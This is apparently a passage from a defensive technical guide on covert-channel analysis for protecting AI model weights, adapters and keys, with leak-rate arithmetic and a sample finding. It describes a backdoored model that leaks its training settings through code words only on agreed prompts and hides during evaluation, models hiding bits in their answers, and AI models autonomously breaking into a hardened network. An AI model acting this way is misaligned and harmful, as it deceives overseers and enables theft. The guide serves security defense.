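In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common way to make an adapter, the developer leaves a large matrix of weights W as it is and trains two thin matrices, A and B. The adapted model uses

W′ = W + AB.

If W has d rows and k columns, A is d × r and B is r × k, where the rank r is small. The adapter therefore needs r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 1, the adapter has 8,192 numbers, while W has about 16.8 million.

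*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of work on such adapters uses between 10,000 and 10 million parameters. At two bytes each, that is 20 KB to 20 MB, which puts the example host's adapter at the top of the range. Higher ranks give larger files. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on training by trial and error, used adapters of rank 32 with 0.27 to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that would be 38 to 69 MB.

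Adapters also grow with the model, but more slowly. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 3 million parameters. A model four times as wide with four times as many layers would have about 512 billion parameters, close to the example model's 500 billion. Its rank-1 adapter would have 16 times as many parameters as the Llama adapter, or about 48 million. A 20 MB adapter for the example model would therefore have to cover only some of its matrices or use a more compact design.

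| Adapter | Size | Time at 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 parameters | 20 KB | 19 days | 44 hours | 27 minutes |
| Rank 1, 8-billion-parameter model | 6 MB | 15 years | 18 months | 5.6 days |
| Example host's adapter | 20 MB | 51 years | 5 years | 18.5 days |
| Rank 1, 512-billion-parameter model | 96 MB | 243 years | 24 years | 89 days |

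The bandwidth argument still works fairly well for the example host's adapter at 1 bit per second, because leaking it would take five years and few adapters will be worth having by then, but it fails at 100 bits per second. With cache colouring, all six processors that Cock and colleagues tested still leaked at rates between these two.

An adapter's value to a thief depends on whether the thief has the base model. The product AB is only a change to the base weights W, so an adapter for a secret model is useless without them. If the base model is public, the adapter may contain everything the developer added, and the thief needs nothing else. The same is true if the thief has already stolen the base model. The thief could then keep that copy up to date by stealing new adapters, which are a tiny fraction of the size of the full model.

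A large file can also contain only a small secret. Suppose the operator of the example host had fine-tuned all the weights of a public model and stored no adapter. The file would still fill 500 GB, but a thief could download the public version and would need to steal only the difference. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* notes that fine-tuned weights are often close to the public ones, which helps an attacker reconstruct them.

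The difference can also be much smaller than the file. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained adapters to imitate models that reinforcement learning had changed, using only 100 randomly chosen problems. Across four pairs of models, the adapters matched the accuracy of those models on two sets of mathematics problems. Two mathematics tests cannot establish that an adapter captured everything the training had changed. But if 0.27% of the example model's parameters were enough, the thief would have to send 1.35 GB, at one byte per parameter. At 100 bits per second, that would take 3.4 years, compared with 1,270 years for the whole file. An operator that fine-tunes a public model should therefore base its calculations on the size of the change.

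### How few bits a useful change needs

Morris and colleagues tried to find the smallest change that still improves a model. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces the two thin matrices with a short list of numbers, v₁ to vᵤ:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a standard factorization of W, so anyone with the base model can calculate them. Each P is a fixed random matrix, which a program can regenerate from its seed. Training changes only the numbers in v, which every layer can share. A thief who has the base model therefore needs to steal only v, the seed and a few settings.

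The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for each correct answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, averaged over six mathematics tests. The sizes are based on an assumed two bytes per parameter.

| Trained parameters | Size of the change | Average score (%) | Share of the full improvement | Time at 1 bit per second |
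|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.3 | 0% | 0 |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 50.1 | 66% | 3.5 minutes |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 53.2 | 87% | 52 minutes |
| 100,352 | 201 KB | 54.6 | 96% | 19 days |
| All 7.6 billion | 15.2 GB | 55.2 | 100% | 3,900 years |

The 13-parameter change is smaller than an encryption key. Small differences in the scores mean little, since a version with 49 parameters did slightly worse than the one with 13. In the paper's best-known result, 13 parameters raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. But the paper also gives a score of 88%, taken from earlier work, for the same model before training, which would make the improvement about 3 percentage points instead of 15.

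Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, needed changes 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning provides so little information. Each attempt is only marked right or wrong, which gives at most one bit. The GSM8K training had 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 KB. Written solutions don't indicate which of their features matter, so a model that imitates them has to store the irrelevant detail as well.

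*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same compactness to prove guarantees about a model's performance on new problems. Such proofs work only if the change made by training is extremely small, so the paper uses TinyLoRA, which can reduce that change to a single number.

These findings come from math problems whose answers a program can check. Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models at every size, possibly because Qwen models had seen similar problems in their original training. A change that teaches a model new facts, such as the contents of a company's files, has to contain those facts, so it cannot shrink to 26 bytes.

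The smallest changes may also not be worth stealing. If 13 numbers are enough to bring out an ability that a public model already has, a thief could probably train a similar set at modest cost. Theft makes more sense when the training was expensive, for instance because the developer had to write thousands of difficult problems or build a system to check the answers. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need smaller changes to reach a given share of their best performance, so in such cases they might be more exposed than small ones.

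### Credentials, recipes and prompts

A slow covert channel can leak a login credential that gives faster access to the weights. Forty random letters and digits contain about 238 bits, which take about four minutes to leak at 1 bit per second. If they open an account that can read the stored weights, the thief can copy the weights without the covert channel. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues include this route in a list of ways to steal weights, in which a dishonest or compromised developer uses valid credentials to copy complete models to outside storage. They also mention fine-tuning jobs on shared computers that leave weights where every user can read them, so a credential with few privileges on such a computer would be enough.

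Unlike an encryption key, a credential can expire. At 0.1 bits per second, a 40-character credential takes 40 minutes to arrive, so one that works for only ten minutes would already have expired. At 1 bit per second, it would arrive in four minutes and work for another six. An operator can further limit the use of a stolen credential by accepting it only from the machine that needs it.

Training recipes, the methods and settings that produce a good model, are also small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes them as compact and easy to transfer. It reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen recipe could save a rival years of work. However, covert channels on a model server are a minor part of the risk of recipe theft. Recipes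 exist in code, documents and people's heads, and they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The experts consulted for the study rated human and organizational routes as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. A model server needs the finished weights but not the recipe, so the operator can keep the recipe elsewhere.

That does not help if the leak begins during training. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes planted training software that makes a model reveal its own training settings, such as the choice of optimizer, through innocent-looking code words in its answers. A codebook of a few dozen entries was enough to cover the possible settings. Picking one of 32 entries conveys 5 bits, which a single short answer can carry.

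A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before each conversation, might run to 2,000 words, or about 12 KB. Compressed to a tenth of its size, it would leak in under three hours at 1 bit per second. A covert channel is seldom the easiest way to get it, since a well-worded request may get the model to output it. Customers' documents and conversations are often as short, and a customer may care about them far more than about the weights.

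### Signals sent inwards

Covert channels can also carry signals into a protected partition, and their rate is then a poor measure of the possible harm. Planted code may already contain everything it needs except the command to start. A 4-bit signal can select one of 16 prepared actions, and at 0.1 bits per second it arrives in 40 seconds. It might make the code start sending, switch to a different secret, or stop during an investigation. The model in *(A)iSpy* performed normally on ordinary inputs and produced its code words only in response to agreed prompts. Code that waits for a signal would also stay inactive during an evaluation, so tests that look for an active sender could miss it.

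Changing even one bit can be enough to expose a victim's memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on confidential virtual machines on Intel servers. Each virtual machine has a debug flag that is normally off. In the processor's default protection mode, the researchers could corrupt the record that contains this flag, and each attempt had a 50% chance of switching it on. They could then read the victim's memory and restore the record, which left the victim's attestation status unchanged. The Hacker News reports a similar result for Mior, an attack on AMD processors that turned on debugging in a virtual machine where it was disabled and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts.

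Neither attack is a covert channel. DDRop requires brief physical access to the server and about $159 of parts, and Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware. But they illustrate how much can depend on a single setting. If planted code can change such a setting, an outside accomplice needs to send it only one bit.

On the example host, anyone who can send the model a prompt can signal to hostile code in the model partition, and no work on covert channels will prevent it, because prompts are a permitted input. The key partition is easier to protect because it receives only decryption requests from the model partition. If its program accepts those requests only in a fixed format and order, a sender can vary little except their timing. Hostile code in the key partition could then receive signals only through that timing or through unlisted paths, such as the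 shared object table, which the network partition can fill. Slowing the table channel to 0.1 bits per second would still let through more than 2,000 four-bit signals a day.

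## Set a limit for each secret and write the finding

The operator can set a limit for each secret, based on its size and how long it must stay secret, instead of using the Orange Book's threshold of 1 bit per second. That threshold is stricter than necessary for the weights on a single host, but about half a million times too loose for a key that must stay secret for two years.

### Divide the size by the time

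The highest tolerable rate is

L = B / (T × m),

where B is the number of bits a thief needs before the theft is useful, T is the time in seconds for which the secret must hold, and m is a safety margin. Every remaining channel on every host that holds the secret counts towards L.

B can be much smaller than the file. A thief may compress the example model to 1 bit per parameter, so B for the bulk weights is 500 billion bits instead of 4 trillion. A thief with part of a 256-bit key can guess the rest. If the operator wants at least 128 bits of the key to stay unknown, which makes guessing infeasible, B is only 128 bits. For the adapter, B is the full 160 million bits, although a thief might compress that too.

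Two years is 63.1 million seconds.

| Secret | Bits a thief needs | Limit before margin (bits per second) | Limit with tenfold margin | Share of each of 1,000 hosts, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk weights, 1 bit per parameter | 500 billion | 7,900 | 790 | 0.8 |
| Adapter | 160 million | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.00025 |
| Encryption key | 128 | 0.000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000000002 |

At 790 bits per second, or 8.6 MB a day from the whole fleet, a thief would have a tenth of the compressed weights after two years. A busy service could not set its egress limit that low, so the operator has to find the channels inside the hosts and slow them.

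The limit depends on T as much as on the size. If the operator retires the adapter after three months, its limit rises from 2.5 to 20 bits per second before any margin. Replacing the key early does not raise its limit in the same way, because the old key still decrypts any stolen copy of the weights.

The margin has to cover better compression, channels the search missed, and poor measurements. A margin of ten is modest, since changing the receiver raised one of Cock and colleagues' measurements from 5 to 2,900 bits per second.

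### Add up the remaining channels

Suppose the operator has removed the shared tables and queues, padded the switches and coloured the caches. Two channels remain between the model and network partitions: the caches and the memory controller. Until the operator tests its own machine, it can use placeholders of 76 bits per second for the caches, the original receiver's worst result after colouring, and 56 for the memory controller, the rate between two GPUs. The total is 132 bits per second.

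One host is then well within the limit of 790 bits per second for the bulk weights, and about six hosts would reach it. A thousand hosts would leak 132,000 bits per second, enough to send the compressed weights in 44 days. The adapter fails even on one host, because the channels carry more than 500 times its limit with the margin. If the caches leaked 2,900 bits per second, a single host would leak almost four times the limit for the bulk weights.

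The model's answers use up part of the same allowance. If a host produces 1,000 tokens per second and a thief can hide 0.03 bits in each without detection, the answers can leak 30 bits per second, nearly 40 times the host's share in a fleet of 1,000. It would make little sense to work hard on the caches and ignore the answers. An analyst should compare the leak rates of both, even though covert channel analysis formally covers only one of them.

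### Put the key out of reach

Without a safety margin, the key's limit is one bit every 5.7 days. Cock and colleagues calculated that testing a channel of 10 bits per second would take 36 days. If the testing time grows in inverse proportion to the rate, a test at the key's limit would take about half a million years. No measurement can certify that a hostile program holding this key leaks it slowly enough, so the operator has to keep the key where no hostile program can read it.

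Where decryption happens matters as much as where the key is stored. A hardware module may keep a master key perfectly secure and still give the host a second key that also decrypts all 500 GB, because the module is too slow to decrypt the files itself.

| Option | What the key still shares with the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate partition that decrypts | The kernel, caches and memory controller | Processor time, and close review of a short program |
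| Hardware module that decrypts | The link for requests and replies | An extra device, and slow loading |
| Split key | Any machine that joins the parts | More machines, any of which can stop the model from loading |
| Separate decryption machine | The link, which carries readable weights | An extra server, and physical protection for the link |
| Decryption inside the accelerator | The chip that runs the model | Hardware features that current chips only partly provide |

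The example host currently uses the separate partition. This option costs least, but it depends on a kernel and a processor that hostile code also uses, and on cryptographic code whose timing does not vary with the key. A hardware module avoids the shared caches and memory. If it decrypted 100 MB per second, loading the weights would take 83 minutes, which an operator might accept for a server that rarely restarts.

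To split a key, the operator picks a random 256-bit number as one part and combines it with the key, bit by bit, to make the other. Neither part alone reveals anything about the key. But an ordinary decryption program needs the whole key, so some machine must join the parts, and a sender there can read the result. The operator can avoid this by encrypting the weights twice and using two machines, each of which holds one key and removes one layer. If both machines run the same compromised software, the thief must steal 512 bits instead of 256, which takes eight and a half minutes at 1 bit per second. Splitting therefore helps only if the machines run different software.

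A separate decryption machine can be much faster than a small module, but it has to send readable weights to the model host. Encrypting the link would put a temporary key on that host, and a thief who had recorded the transfer could use the key to read all of it. Decrypting inside the accelerator avoids this problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for accelerators that run only signed code, store keys in a dedicated secure element the host cannot access, and decrypt data only after blocking the host from the relevant memory. Even then, an attacker might get data out by combining several permitted operations, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this. The isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also depends on protections in the main processor.

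For the example host, the most practical choice today is probably to decrypt the weights on a small separate machine in the same locked rack, connected only to the model host. This machine should accept requests in one fixed format and reply at fixed times. Hostile code in the model partition could then obtain only weights it can already read.

### Whether "hard to exploit" still counts

Recent results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, give analysts reason not to accept a channel just because few people have the expertise to use it. Common Criteria evaluators do consider expertise when they rate a weakness, along with the time and equipment an attack needs.

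AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI had planted no route into it. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models started with network access but no login for the Windows systems. Their goal was the password hash of one administrator account, a very small secret at 128 bits. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

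The test was easier than a real attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off. According to Zorz, no human or AI defenders responded to the attacks, a Windows feature that helps protect credentials was off, and the systems lacked recent patches. A misconfigured router also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. The network had this unintended path even though the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the security architecture.

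The models AISI tested did the kind of work that building a covert channel requires, though AISI did not test a covert channel or a separation kernel. The models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and made their own tools, drawing on knowledge of operating systems and cryptography. An attacker who can buy such work for a few hundred dollars can try many senders and receivers. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organization.

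Expertise was never much of an obstacle for the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The AISI results suggest that attackers with far less money may soon have similar skills in some areas.

A finding can still rely on a physical limit if somebody has checked that it holds. For example, the processor channel that needs a separate timing signal does not work without one, however skilled the attacker is. But a finding should not rate a channel as safer because an attack would take skill or patience.

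Operators can use the same models to attack their own treated hosts before deployment. A failed attack is useful evidence, but it goes out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into AISI's network, but the next models could.

### What current guidance asks for

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from AI companies, published its draft standard in March 2026. SL5, or Security Level 5, comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights and means protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states. The draft puts machines with access to the weights in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection. Hardware at each enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave.

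This turns the bandwidth argument into a requirement. The main condition for the cap to work is that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the operator needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues, who state this condition, leave the thresholds to be set according to the size of the model and the threat. The calculation above is one way to set them for the weights.

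A 32-byte key would pass under any usable cap. This matters because transfers that exceed the cap have to move between enclaves on encrypted disks, and a thief who steals one of those disks and obtains its key has the model. The network's isolation helps, since a key that leaks from an enclave still has to get out of the surrounding network.

The draft lists side-channel attacks among the threats, but its section on protecting systems and communications doesn't require covert channel analysis, even though the NIST catalogue of security controls it builds on includes such a requirement. Under that control, SC-31, an organization identifies possible covert channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth. Optional additions are to test the channels, measure their bandwidth in the operational environment and reduce it to a value the organization chooses. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also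 needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, but NIST's baseline for high-impact systems does not include SC-31. An operator who wants the analysis should therefore ask for SC-31 by name and supply the limits.

NSA's *Information Assurance Guidance for Systems Based on a Security Real-Time Operating System* (2005) gives the clearest advice on when a whole system needs covert channel analysis. It covers embedded systems built on separation kernels and sorts them into four scenarios.

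| Scenario | Data and users | Connections and site | Advice on covert channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to Secret; every user has clearance for all of it | Few connections, secure site | No system-level analysis |
| B | Up to Top Secret; some users lack clearance for part of it | Few connections, secure site | Systematic analysis, with special attention to cryptography |
| C | Up to Secret; some users have no clearance | Internet connection, exposed site | Systematic analysis |
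| D | Up to Top Secret with extra restrictions; some users have no clearance | Internet connection, exposed site | Do not build it; redesign the system |

Model weights are not classified, so the comparison is loose. But the NSA adds that a scenario B system with broad network connections should follow the advice for D, even on a secure site. If the weights are worth as much to a state as Top Secret data, the example host belongs in D. The NSA objects to D because a single component would separate the most sensitive information from the most capable attackers. It recommends dividing the system, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Once a fleet is large, the network partition needs its own machine.

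Some of the older advice is too lenient for protecting model weights. When an evaluated kernel moves unchanged to new hardware, the NSA suggests considering penetration tests but sees no need for a full re-evaluation. New hardware can bring new channels, so the operator should at least repeat the channel measurements. The NSA is stricter about devices that access memory directly, which it wants evaluated as thoroughly as the kernel unless an equally well-evaluated mechanism restricts the addresses they can reach. On a model server, either the accelerators or the IOMMU would need that level of evaluation.

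### Write the finding

According to the NSA, the analysis is meant to identify and quantify the channels and the "associated residual risk". The finding should let someone outside the team repeat the work and see what risk the operator is accepting. Here is an example finding for one channel on the example host, using the placeholder rate.

| Part of the finding | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Channel | Model partition to network partition, through the memory controller |
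| Configuration | Exact kernel, firmware, processor and accelerator versions; schedule; cache settings; 1,000 hosts |
| Assumptions | Hostile code controls both partitions; the attacker has no physical access |
| Method | Shared resource matrix from source code and hardware manuals, then tests with several senders and receivers |
| Worst case | Other programs idle; every core and accelerator available to the sender |
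| Measured capacity | 56 bits per second on one host; 56,000 across the fleet |
| Limit | 790 bits per second across the fleet for the bulk weights |
| Treatment | Move the network partition to a separate machine, then measure the link between them |
| Remaining capacity | 56,000 bits per second until the move |
| Gaps | Accelerator firmware not examined |
| Decision | Rejected for the full fleet by the chief security officer |

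At 56,000 bits per second, the compressed weights would leak in 103 days, so the rejection is easy to justify. The finding for the key should list, instead of a rate, every program and device that can read the key and explain why the operator trusts each one. The operator can't rely on A.COVERT_CHANNELS, the assumption that applications are trustworthy enough not to use the channels, for any program in the model partition.

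Somebody also has to accept the remaining risk. In the NSA's process, a certifier examines the system and makes recommendations, and an accreditor decides whether to accept the risk. A private company has no accreditor by default. For the physical security of buildings, Thiergart and colleagues give that role to the company's chief security officer or a site security manager, but they leave open whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The same doubt applies to covert channels. At a minimum, the person who signs should not be responsible for the service's speed or revenue, because most of the treatments reduce one or the other. The acceptance should also expire when the hardware, firmware, configuration or number of hosts changes.

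A reviewer can spot many weak findings without repeating any measurements:

- The analyst applies one threshold to every secret, so a channel that is safe for the weights also passes for the key.
- The capacity is for one host, although a thousand hosts hold the same weights.
- The matrix has no rows for the accelerators, or has blank ones with no note that nobody examined them.
- The rate comes from a busy machine or a single receiver.
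- A stated maximum is lower than the simple estimate from the same timings.
- The treatment for a cache channel is auditing, although reading memory leaves no entry in the log.
- The tests used a different processor, or the same one with its caches off.
- The only reason for accepting a fast channel is that it would be hard to exploit.
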